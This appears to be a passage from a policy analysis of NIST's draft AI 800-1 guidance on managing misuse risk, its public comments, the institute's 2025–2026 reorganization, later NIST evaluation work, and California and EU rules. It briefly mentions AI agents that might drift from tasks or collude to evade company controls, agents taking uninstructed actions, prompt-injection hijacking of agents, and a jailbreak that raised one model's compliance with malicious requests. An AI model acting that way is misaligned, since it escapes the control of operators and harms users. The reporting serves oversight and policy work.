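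AISI and the center disagreed more sharply about laboratory tests. AISI wrote that organizations "typically find it valuable" to use a safe substitute instead of making a dangerous agent. The center wanted AISI to recommend firmly against tests involving dangerous, transmissible agents. It feared that developers would feel pressure to run risky experiments to confirm that a model had revealed something dangerous, and that the resulting protocols could help an attacker. AISI's wording reflects that a test closer to the real task usually gives better evidence, but the center has the stronger argument, because a slightly better risk estimate isn't worth the chance of starting the outbreak that the test is meant to help prevent.

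It also asked AISI to say more about accidents. A well-meaning user might follow a model's instructions for making a supposedly harmless substance that is actually toxic, and the center expected such cases to make up a significant share of the harm. AISI had mentioned unintentional harm in one sentence of the appendix, while the main text excluded accidents. CDT reasonably defends the exclusion on the grounds that one document can't cover every risk, but AISI should at least have made the appendix and the main text agree.

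CDT took the same view of bias, a change from the first round. In 2024, CDT and Data & Society had objected when AISI left out bias and discrimination. CDT now thanked AISI for stating the guidance's limits clearly, and asked only that developers not use those limits as an excuse to ignore other risks.

The largest gap the biologists identified was in which models the draft covered. Some AI models work directly with biological sequences and structures, for example to design proteins. EBRC warned that the most dangerous models might be specialized tools like these, which fall outside AISI's definition, and thought they deserved separate guidance. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted NIST AI 800-1 to include the largest of these models because, in its view, they meet the definition and are the greatest source of risk from new pathogens.

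AISI had requested information about biological models in a separate effort in October 2024, and left them out of the appendix. Leaving them out makes sense for narrow tools, since much of the appendix is about models that answer questions and coach people. But a developer whose biological model meets the definition would still have to follow guidance written for chatbots. The center also pointed out that a general model could help a novice operate a specialized one, and wanted tests of that combination. AISI had listed specialized models among the tools testers might connect, but wrote very little about this.

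None of the five groups assessed the appendix on cyber misuse, so the published comments contain no outside opinion of its method for estimating harm.

### Risk limits and outside scrutiny

The Center for AI Policy asked AISI to recommend that companies decide what level of risk is unacceptable before they measure it. The center had praised the thresholds in the first draft, but AISI removed the practice of setting them from the second. Under the second draft, a developer should still plan what to do if its safeguards prove inadequate, and record that a release falls within its risk tolerance. But Halden could measure a risk of 4.3 percentage points and only then decide that it tolerates 5. Setting the limit first would leave a record if Halden later changed it.

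CDT focused on who does the assessing, and wanted independent experts to help write threat profiles, design tests and take part in red teams. It also wanted independent evaluators to examine models before release. AISI had listed independence as a consideration when choosing a red team, but elsewhere it generally asked for relevant experts without saying they should come from outside the company. CDT accepted that developers sometimes need their own experts to handle sensitive information, and objected only to relying on them exclusively.

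It also recommended including social scientists among the experts. A programmer can test whether Halden's model writes an exploit, but someone who has studied ransomware gangs is more likely to know how they choose targets and whether they would attack hospitals. Several of Halden's most uncertain numbers concern this kind of behavior.

Both groups were dissatisfied with the advice on documentation. CDT wanted AISI to explain the purpose of each document and have developers consult the people who would use it. The Center for AI Policy wanted to know which documents developers should share beyond their public reports, a question it had also raised in the first round. AISI answered that developers should share detailed information with others in the supply chain "as appropriate," which leaves the decision almost entirely to the developer.

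AISI had already recommended protecting and rewarding people who report flaws related to misuse, but the Center for AI Policy wanted companies to commit specifically to not retaliating against employees who raise safety concerns in good faith. It also wanted developers to report security incidents as well as confirmed misuse. If someone stole Halden's weights, Halden might have no misuse to report for months. An early warning would let other developers look for the same intruder and give hospitals time to prepare.

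### Monitoring after release

CDT worried that developers would read private conversations to prevent misuse. AISI had told them to protect users' privacy and suggested automated scans before any human review. CDT wanted AISI to encourage methods that show the developer only anonymized, aggregated information, and cited a system called Clio as an example. With such a system, Halden could see that attacks on hospital software were becoming more common. It would still need a way to identify the accounts responsible before it could close them, so it would probably have to combine this approach with the one AISI suggested.

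The Institute for Security and Technology proposed a new practice, 6.6, under which developers would study how well they detect and respond to misuse and fix the weaknesses they find. AISI already recommended testing detection systems periodically. Under the new practice, developers would also review the misuse they had missed, examine why safeguards had failed, and share the lessons with others. For example, Halden, having discovered the jailbreak four months after release, would search its old logs for earlier attacks and investigate why its filter hadn't caught them. A developer of open weights could review only incidents that other people reported.

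The group also wanted a more detailed timeline, with seven stages from data collection to ongoing maintenance, so that developers could assign each measure to the stage where it would help most. AISI's diagram uses overlapping stages adapted from the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. The Center for AI Policy liked that AISI presented the process as one that developers repeat. The two ideas are compatible, since a developer can repeat the seven stages.

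The Institute for Security and Technology asked AISI to treat an AI model as a possible insider threat. It said agents might drift from their assigned tasks or work together to get around a company's controls, though it called research on this underdeveloped. It also warned that when many agents interact, it becomes harder to trace an outcome to the intentions of the person who deployed them, and therefore to decide who is liable.

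AISI had defined misuse as something people do deliberately, so an agent acting on its own wouldn't count. The Center for AI Policy suggested a separate document on misalignment and loss of control, which fits that definition better. Some protections would belong in both documents. For example, if Halden prevents any single account from copying the weights, that limits both a misbehaving agent and a dishonest employee.

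## January 2025 to December 2026: the institute's reorganization and the fate of the guidance

After the second comment period closed in March 2025, NIST would normally have revised the text and issued a final version. By December 5, 2026, it had not announced a final version, a third draft, or a withdrawal. During 2025 and 2026, the government cancelled the executive order behind the guidance, twice renamed the institute that wrote it, and assigned that institute mainly to test models.

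### The end of the order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, five days after the second draft appeared. This ended the presidential instruction to write the guidance but didn't cancel the draft. NIST can publish voluntary guidance without an executive order, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) had also cited a statute. NIST updated its notice about the draft on February 4 and continued to invite comments.

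On January 23, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The review covered the second draft because AISI had described it in the Federal Register as a response to Biden's order. NIST has not announced what, if anything, the reviewers decided about the draft.

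### From AISI to CAISI

In June 2025, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established AISI as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." He didn't mention NIST AI 800-1 in his statement, and his complaint doesn't describe the guidance well, because following it was voluntary.

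NIST describes the center's tasks in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page that uses the center's newer name. The main ones are to:

- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers, and test models for capabilities that may threaten national security;
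- compare American systems with those of adversaries, and look for backdoors and foreign influence in the latter;
- represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

The reorganization didn't rule out finishing the misuse guidance, which would fit within the first task. But the center is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." AISI's list of harms also included child sexual abuse material and intimate imagery made without consent, which are demonstrable but not usually matters of national security.

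The word "demonstrable" could also matter, because AISI wanted developers to estimate a model's dangers before training it, when those dangers can't yet be demonstrated. Halden's forecast that its model would write a working exploit in 30% to 80% of trials was a guess based on an older model. If the center waits for a demonstration, it can still test the finished model, but it will have less advice for Halden on whether to train it.

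By October 2026, the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The federal government had adopted "super intelligence" (SI) as its name for artificial intelligence, although some experts considered the term more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*.

The White House was also taking a larger role in running the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to co-manage it. The administration now planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men.

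### Open weights in the AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. It contains more than 90 recommended actions, over 25 of which name NIST, according to a presentation by NIST (2026).

The plan favors open models. The White House cited their benefits to start-ups, researchers and organizations with confidential data, and saw a strategic advantage if people around the world built on American models. It left the decision whether to release a model openly "fundamentally up to the developer" and said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. Its proposals included giving researchers and start-ups better access to computing power and helping small businesses adopt open models.

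AISI had also left the decision to the developer, but it gave the developer a procedure for making it. The plan's section on open models contains no such procedure and doesn't repeat NTIA's 2024 advice that the government keep the option of restricting some classes of open-weight model.

Elsewhere in the plan, the White House addressed misuse by recommending that CAISI evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks, including those from hacking and from chemical and biological weapons. It also recommended that institutions with federal research funding buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. AISI had suggested that developers work with such suppliers, but the government is in a much better position to require screening.

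The plan calls for rewriting one NIST document, the AI Risk Management Framework, by removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The plan doesn't name NIST AI 800-1 as a document to change or finish, and NIST's summary of its tasks under the plan doesn't mention it.

### Still a second public draft

NIST AI 800-1 is formally still a draft. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), the old institute's page for its guidance, was last updated on January 17, 2025, and still carries a request for comments, though the deadline passed in March 2025. NIST's news about the center had nothing about NIST AI 800-1 newer than the second draft as of June 2026, and neither did NIST's broader list of AI news as of December 5, 2026. None of these pages carries a notice that NIST has finalized, withdrawn or replaced the guidance.

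NIST also included the second draft in a list of "current drafts" dated March 2, 2026, but NIST seems to leave drafts on that list whether or not anyone is still working on them. The list also includes the first draft, which the second plainly replaced, and drafts of other documents going back to 2019.

NIST's numbering of its newer AI documents is a small sign that it may have dropped the misuse guidance. In the fall of 2026, NIST began issuing AI documents in a new series, SP 2400. Its guide to attacks on machine learning, formerly NIST AI 100-2, became SP 2400-102 in a draft that NIST (2026) released on November 9. Renumbered the same way, the misuse guidance would become SP 2400-801, but two weeks later NIST gave that number to an initial draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. This pattern rests on only one renumbered document, though, and NIST could easily give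 the misuse guidance another number.

Developers can still follow the second draft, and some of its advice is as useful as it was in 2025. But they can't present it as NIST's settled view, because NIST has not publicly responded to the comments on it and some of its wording depends on an executive order that has since been revoked.

### Why it stalled

NIST has given no reason for leaving the guidance unfinished, so any explanation is an inference from what the government did instead.

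The loss of the executive order can't fully explain what happened to the guidance, because CAISI published other voluntary guidance after the revocation, some of it numbered in the same series. The loss probably mattered mainly because the order had given the work a deadline and a sponsor. Without either, the guidance had to compete with the new administration's own projects.

By March 2026, the center had five areas of focus, according to NIST: spreading the use of AI through the economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Secure deployment is the closest to managing misuse. At the time, NIST planned to publish its next guidelines on the security of AI agents and on ways to stop competitors from copying models.

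Officials may also have disliked the subject. NIST AI 800-1 is partly about when a developer should delay a release, and the administration wanted American companies to move quickly. The center's later work is consistent with this, because it has a lot about how to measure a model and very little about when the results should lead a developer to hold the model back. But the work could look much the same if the center's small staff was just busy with the tasks in the Action Plan.

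The White House's involvement in managing the center could help explain why work on the guidance didn't resume. It is a poor explanation for the early delay because, by the account Reuters relayed, it began around April 2026, more than a year after comments closed. In May 2026, Commerce announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to submit models to CAISI for testing, then removed the announcement. According to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines*, The Washington Post's source attributed the removal to sensitivities within the White House. If so, a guide to delaying releases would probably have been more sensitive than a notice about testing agreements.

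### Better measurement

Most of the later work develops Objective 4, on measuring risk. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft of NIST AI 800-2, with comments due by March 31, 2026. The draft covers tests that a computer runs and grades without human help, and is meant to make their results valid, transparent and reproducible. AISI had included such tests in its appendix on measurement. NIST AI 800-2 gives more detail on how to run them but doesn't cover the expert red teams and trials with human participants that AISI also recommended.

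NIST AI 800-3 covers the statistics of such tests. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the document distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, its expected performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST recommended statistical models that can estimate uncertainty more precisely than simple averages if evaluators specify them correctly.

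Suppose Halden tests its model once on each of 50 software flaws and it exploits 30 of them. Its benchmark accuracy is 60%. Halden cares about flaws in general, though, and another 50 might have been easier or harder. If the 50 are a random sample, the standard error is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 50) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 percentage points. The model's generalized accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. Running the same 50 tests many more times would give Halden a more precise benchmark score, but it would still have a sample of only 50 flaws.

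This uncertainty makes no difference for Halden, because with 20 gangs and a 2% chance of disaster per exploit, publishing the weights would add about 17 to 26 percentage points of yearly risk, and Halden's limit is 2. The uncertainty would matter for a much weaker model. Halden calculated earlier that it could publish a model only if each gang had at most about a 5% chance of getting a working exploit. Even a model that failed on all 50 flaws could have a true success rate of almost 6%, so Halden would need about 60 failures in a row to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 5%.

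On November 24, 2026, the center released NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The draft, numbered SP 2400-801, is open for comment until February 22, 2027. A shared method for evaluating uplift would be particularly valuable because even the biology trial by Hong and colleagues left a lot of uncertainty about the size of the effect.

CAISI has also tested models itself, including open-weight ones from China. In September 2025, it reported that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. This comparison is useful to a company choosing a model for its customers, but less informative about what a criminal could do with the weights after removing the refusals.

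In 2026, the center evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.AI released on June 16. Such tests could give other developers the well-studied proxy models they have lacked. If CAISI publishes thorough results for the strongest open-weight models, Halden has a better baseline for its marginal risk. But CAISI tested GLM-5.2 after Z.AI published the weights, too late to affect the release.

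### Agents, incidents and theft

In early 2026, CAISI began an initiative on standards for AI agents, aiming for agents that people could adopt with confidence and that would operate securely and work with one another. NIST received about 400 responses to a request for information on agent security. Much of CAISI's research on agent security concerns hijacking, in which an attacker harms a user by planting instructions in an email or web page that the user's agent will read. NIST AI 800-1 mainly addresses misuse by users themselves, which an agent does not prevent by following its user's instructions perfectly.

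In October 2026, the center, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. The practices apply when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that break its operator's rules or security measures. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to take it.

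This is almost the reverse of AISI's definition of misuse. The agencies have covered such agents in a separate document, as the Center for AI Policy suggested in 2025.

Some of the advice would work for misuse too. The agencies want developers to monitor for unexpected activity, check that the monitoring works, keep evidence, stop activity that shouldn't be happening, and tell the government and the public. Halden could use the same logs and staff to deal with a ransomware gang. But these practices depend on the organization controlling the computers that run the agent, and none of the ten practices covers publishing weights.

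NIST has also worked on incidents that involve misuse. More than 400 people attended a workshop in May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report, which covers cyberattacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST listed as future work updating its guidance on cybersecurity incidents, exploring resources for model developers, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. The trade groups and open-source organizations that commented in 2024 had wanted much the same clarification. NIST AI 800-4, the review of monitoring after deployment, covers a related topic, but it describes current methods and their gaps and doesn't give developers guidance.

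Two of NIST's plans concern Objective 3. One is guidance against distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. AISI had briefly mentioned protection against extraction through large numbers of queries. The other plan is a security standard for AI data centers, with baseline requirements and stricter additions. More secure data centers would make Halden's weights harder to steal, but Halden would still have to decide how secure they need to be before it trains a model.

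| Objective in NIST AI 800-1 | Later NIST work | What the later work leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Anticipate misuse | Government tests of hacking, chemical and biological capabilities | Threat profiles and forecasts that developers write before training |
| 2. Plan for managing risk | None specific to misuse | Which safeguards a given capability calls for |
| 3. Protect against theft | Planned work on distillation and data centers | When the risk of theft should delay training |
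| 4. Measure the risk | NIST AI 800-2 and 800-3, and the uplift draft | How hard to try to fine-tune a model before publishing its weights |
| 5. Decide on release | None | Nearly all of it, including whether to publish weights |
| 6. Monitor and respond | NIST AI 800-4, incident practices and workshop report | Methods for developers who can't see how people use their models |
| 7. Share information | Advice on telling others about incidents | Regular public reports on misuse risk |

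The fifth row matters most for open-weight models. The newer documents can help a developer better estimate what its model can do, but NIST's only advice on how to act on that estimate is still in the January 2025 draft.

CAISI's agreements with developers serve some of the purposes of the missing guidance. According to NIST, they can give CAISI access to a model before and after deployment, let it share results confidentially, and waive the terms of service so that its testers can try to break the safeguards. The waiver resembles the safe harbor in practice 6.4, but it protects a government agency, not outsiders such as a student who finds a jailbreak. A developer may well change its plans after seeing CAISI's results, but the public can't tell whether it did.

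### California's law

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to describe in it how the developer incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices." The law doesn't name NIST AI 800-1. A developer could cite the draft, but it could also reasonably decide that an unfinished draft isn't a national standard and ignore it, which would have been harder with a final version.

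Several duties in the law resemble AISI's practices. Developers have to describe how they set thresholds, test models, use outside evaluators and respond to incidents. They also have to describe how they protect "unreleased model weights." The word "unreleased" excludes published weights, which resolves the complaint that Mozilla and the AI Alliance made about theft.

The law covers far fewer harms. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. Halden's threat profile, in which criminals use the model as an assistant to attack a hospital, might therefore fall outside the law.

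California's rule on marginal risk is stricter than AISI's in one respect. AISI let developers count existing models as part of the baseline, but California's law excludes the risk from information only if people can already get that information in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model." Halden could therefore cite a textbook or a website, but not a rival's open-weight model. The exclusion applies only to information, so it leaves open the harder question of how to treat a model that does the work itself.

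The law also lets California accept a federal guidance document in place of its own rules on reporting critical safety incidents, if the federal standard is roughly as strict or stricter. NIST AI 800-1 would be a poor candidate, because AISI let each developer define which incidents it reports. But provisions like this can give voluntary federal guidance legal force, as SIIA warned in 2024. New York has since revised its RAISE Act to resemble California's law, and Illinois has passed a similar one.

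### The European code

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk." The AI Act exempts open-source developers from some documentation duties unless their models are in this class.

The code has no separate procedure for open-weight models. Developers who sign it agree to choose safeguards that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, and to consider how they will release the model. They must protect the weights from theft until they publish them, unless the model is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This exemption applies the idea of marginal risk to security, and it is more definite than AISI's "if necessary."

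Signatories also use measurable tiers to define in advance how much systemic risk they will accept, and they leave a safety margin. On this point, the code is closer to AISI's first draft than to its second, and closer to what MIRI and the GovAI researchers had requested. Meta, then the best-known American developer of open-weight models, declined to sign the code, but Mistral AI, which also publishes weights, signed it.

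These similarities don't show that the EU or California copied AISI. By 2025, many companies had published their own frameworks, and governments and companies had agreed on some of the same ideas at the 2024 Seoul summit. AISI drew on that work too, so influence could have run in either direction.

### Company frameworks and the White House accord

Company practice is just as hard to trace to the drafts. OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss closely matched AISI's advice to test a model as an attacker would use it, but OpenAI ran the test under its own Preparedness Framework, first published before either draft. Many companies pair dangerous capabilities with safeguards, as AISI recommended in the second draft, but they were already doing so when AISI adopted the idea. Better evidence of influence would be a company doing something it would otherwise have skipped, and Paskov and colleagues' review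 suggests that few open-weight developers did so.

The federal government has meanwhile been writing new expectations for developers with less public discussion. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but did not publish it at the time, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. AISI had released two drafts of NIST AI 800-1 for public comment, and open-model developers used the first round to get several passages changed, but they haven't seen the White House framework and so can't object to its contents.

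Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due in January 2027 under a separate White House accord with AI companies. It is too early to know whether they will draw on NIST AI 800-1. AISI's drafts would be a convenient starting point because they already list the records a developer should keep and have been through two rounds of comments. If the new standards cover release decisions, whoever writes them will also have to decide what to ask of a company that plans to publish its model's weights.
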